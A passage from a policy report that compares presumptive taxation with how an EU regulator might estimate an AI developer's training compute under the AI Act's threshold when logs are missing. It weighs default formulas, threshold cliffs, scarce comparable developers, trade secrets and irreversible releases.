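A published formula for compute would have a similar effect. Suppose the regulator announced it would always assume 40 per cent utilisation for developers without logs. A developer with a well-tuned program could rent 7 million chip-hours, run at 55 per cent, and use about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If it then lost its logs, the formula would give 9.97 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just under the threshold. Another developer might stop at 2.7 million chip-hours to avoid keeping logs, even though its model needed 3 million.

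Keeping the method secret would avoid this, but developers would then not know what records they needed. Under the model rule, the order of evidence and the usual range of utilisation are public, but the figure depends on what the regulator finds. A developer can then predict which records will help it, but can't be sure that losing them will produce a figure just below the threshold. Yitzhaki also notes that people consider it unethical to tax something that taxpayers can no longer change. The duty to keep logs, and any default that depends on it, should therefore apply only to runs that begin after the duty takes effect.

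A default based on experienced developers would probably overestimate a new developer's compute, because a first large run is likely to waste more chip time. For a similar reason, Logue and Vettori suggest that start-ups should be free to choose the ordinary income tax for their first few years, since their profits are almost always below the average for their trade. Under the model rule, a new developer could challenge the default with a short test on its own machines, and the regulator could provide the expert to run it.

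### Where the comparison with tax is weakest

#### A threshold is all or nothing

If an officer overestimates the British café's sales by £6,000, the owner owes £1,000 too much. If a developer is far above the threshold, a compute regulator could overestimate its run by 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without any effect. But overestimating by 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> could impose all the duties on a developer that used 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. No available method can reliably distinguish 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> from 1.01 × 10<sup>25</sup> without good records.

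Tax law has some sharp boundaries. Logue and Vettori describe a possible "cliff effect" where a business that earns slightly more moves from a presumptive tax to a much higher ordinary one. But such boundaries are a side effect of some tax rules, while in the AI Act the threshold is the only reason to estimate compute.

The best reply is that crossing the threshold should trigger closer scrutiny of a model, not decide by itself which rules apply, as Heim (2024) argues in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*. An estimate can be fairly rough if its main consequence is further examination. The AI Act follows this approach only in part, because a developer has to comply while it contests the presumption. During that period, crossing the threshold is still enough to impose the obligations.

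Under the proposal constructed here, a legislature could also reduce the cliff by imposing duties in stages. If the regulator's range included the threshold, the developer would first have to protect its model against theft and let experts test it. The more expensive duties would follow only if the tests or better evidence justified them.

A more basic objection is that compute is not a good enough guide to risk to justify so much effort over a missing number. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues against relying on compute because developers can increasingly get strong results from smaller specialised models, or by training a model on another's outputs. It calls for the EU's AI Office to reconsider the thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, though the paper states that the views are the authors'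 own. If the argument is right, even a better estimate of compute would be a poor measure of the danger, which is a good reason to test the model instead of litigating a figure for two years. But the objection doesn't settle what to do about missing logs while the threshold remains law.

#### Few developers are comparable

Germany's table of markups draws on thousands of audits, and the BFH still doubts that it is representative. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Even if the developers of all these models gave the regulator their logs, the sample would be tiny. The developers would also use different chips, networks and training methods, and a figure from two years ago might be out of date.

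The regulator needs less from its comparisons than a tax officer does, though. It can count the chip-hours from a bill, so it needs comparisons only to estimate utilisation, and smaller runs on similar machines can help with that. Utilisation also physically can't exceed 100 per cent of the correct peak, whereas a markup has no upper limit.

These replies are weakest for the largest runs, which may use chips and methods that nobody else has tried. For those runs, the regulator should acknowledge a wider range of possible compute figures. It should not treat three similar companies as an industry average just because no others exist.

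#### A rebuttal may reveal trade secrets

A café owner reveals very little by producing her milk invoices, but a developer that wants to disprove its default figure may have to reveal how large its model is, how many tokens it processed and how it divided its chips between projects. Competitors would like to know all of this. Counting the risk of a leak, rebuttal could cost much more than the €0.5 million in the example, and some developers might accept duties they don't owe to avoid that risk.

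Heim suggests that cloud companies can check a customer's total compute use without seeing its model or data. This would help a developer that was never close to the threshold. If the cloud company confirmed that the developer rented 4,000 H100s for 25 days, and the developer had used no other chips, earlier model or faster number format, that would settle the dispute. Confirming a 60-day rental would not, because the 60-day bill is what caused the dispute. The developer would then need evidence of what the chips did.

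A neutral expert could examine that evidence in confidence. For the invented developer, the expert would check the parameter and token counts, redo the calculation, and tell the regulator only that the total was below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the regulator disagreed, the tribunal could see the details in a closed hearing. Meyers and colleagues propose safeguards for trade secrets when companies share information about AI incidents, but using a neutral expert to rebut a default figure is this report's own idea.

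Secrecy can also hurt the developer. If the regulator bases its range on confidential logs from competitors, the developer can't check whether those runs were similar to its own. The German tax court would give such figures less weight when the authority won't explain where they came from. The same expert could check the competitors' logs and report how many runs were in the sample and how closely they matched the developer's, without naming the competitors.

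#### A refund cannot undo a release

The strongest argument for choosing a default above the threshold when the evidence is evenly balanced is that the effects of setting the figure too low may be impossible to reverse. If a tribunal finds that a trader paid too much VAT, HMRC can refund the money. But if a regulator sets a developer's compute too low, people may have used the model for a year before anyone notices. If the developer published the model's weights, others will have copied them, and nobody can recall every copy.

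Wrongly imposing duties on a developer is also hard to reverse. A developer that wins its challenge after eight months of unnecessary duties can recover its legal costs, but not the customers who signed with a competitor in the meantime. A rule that treated only failing to regulate a model as irreversible would understate the harm to developers who lost their logs by accident.

The regulator should separate the duties that a developer can later drop without much loss from those it can't. As soon as it issues a provisional figure above the threshold, it could require safety tests and better protection for the model's weights. If the developer later challenges the figure and wins, it has lost some money and staff time, and the regulator could repay the cost if the figure had no reasonable basis. The regulator should delay a release only if it has a further reason, such as a bad test result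 or a developer that is withholding evidence.

A tax officer can't count the sandwiches a café sold last year, but an AI developer usually still has the model, and experts can test it while the parties argue about the compute. If the model performs no better than models that are clearly below the threshold, the regulator can reasonably wait for the tribunal. If it matches the most advanced models, the European Commission can designate it without a compute figure.
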